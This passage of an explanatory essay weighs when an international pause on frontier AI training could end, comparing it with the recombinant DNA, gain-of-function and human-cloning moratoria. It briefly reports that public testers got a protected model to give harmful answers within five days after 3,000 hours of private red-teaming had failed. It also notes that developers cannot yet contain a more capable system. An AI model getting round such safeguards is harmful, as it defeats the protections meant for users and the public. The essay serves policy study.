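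In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none found a way to do so in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A government that had ended a pause because of the first result would have ended it too early. A stricter condition, that researchers completely explain a model's outputs, might make the pause last a very long time, since Anthropic's interpretability team has found this difficult even for existing models.

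A council of experts could instead weigh several kinds of evidence. Finke suggests asking it to compare the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might reject its answer if they were more or less cautious than the council or cared more about jobs. A country that expected this would be less willing to sign.

### What earlier scientific moratoria achieved

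Barnett listed three past moratoria that governments or scientists soon lifted and three that became lasting bans. Six cases are too few to say how likely a pause on AI is to become permanent, so the details of individual cases are more useful than the count.

| Moratorium | Length | What people learned | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | How to match laboratory precautions to the likely danger | Scientists agreed on safety rules at Asilomar |
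| US funding of some gain-of-function research | October 2014 to December 2017 | Only a small part of the work raised serious concern | The government adopted a new review procedure |
| Human reproductive cloning | Since 1997 | Cloning mammals remains inefficient and risky | Nothing so far |

Biologists resumed recombinant DNA research before they had proved it was safe. In about seven months they agreed on precautions such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Much of the reassuring evidence came later. In one set of experiments, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. This history supports resuming AI training in small steps once there are rules, without waiting for certainty.

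Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make a virus more dangerous or easier to spread. The US government paused funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS after several laboratory accidents. The pause halted 21 projects, but officials later let ten continue. A long risk assessment helped them decide which experiments needed extra review, though it did not settle how likely an accident was to start a pandemic. President Trump's first administration lifted the pause, but in May 2025 he decided that the controls were too weak and ordered another halt to the most dangerous work. A moratorium can thus end in an orderly way after three years of study, and its end can still look premature a few years later.

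Bans on human cloning, by contrast, have generally had no end date. After the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people. His bioethics commission called the procedure unsafe and proposed a legal ban that would expire after three to five years. Congress never passed a ban, but many other countries did. In 2018 Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by the method used for Dolly, but obtained only two live births from 79 implanted embryos. The safety objection therefore still holds, and many people would oppose human cloning even if it became safe.

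An AI pause might last for a similar reason, since some of its supporters object to the concentration of power or the loss of jobs as well as to misalignment. But cloning is a poor guide to how long a pause would last, because hardly anyone stood to profit from cloning people, while AI companies and governments would have enormous incentives to end a pause.

The two research pauses are poor guides for other reasons. Biologists already knew a lot about containing microbes, so they could resume under precautions they had reason to trust. AI developers have no comparable knowledge of how to contain a system more capable than themselves. The biologists also stopped only a limited set of experiments while most of their field continued, whereas a halt to frontier training would stop the main work of some of the world's richest companies.

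The bans on altering human reproduction also stayed in place after a violation. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, despite a broad consensus against such experiments, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. If supporters of an AI pause are right about superintelligence, there might be no chance to restore the pause after one successful violation.
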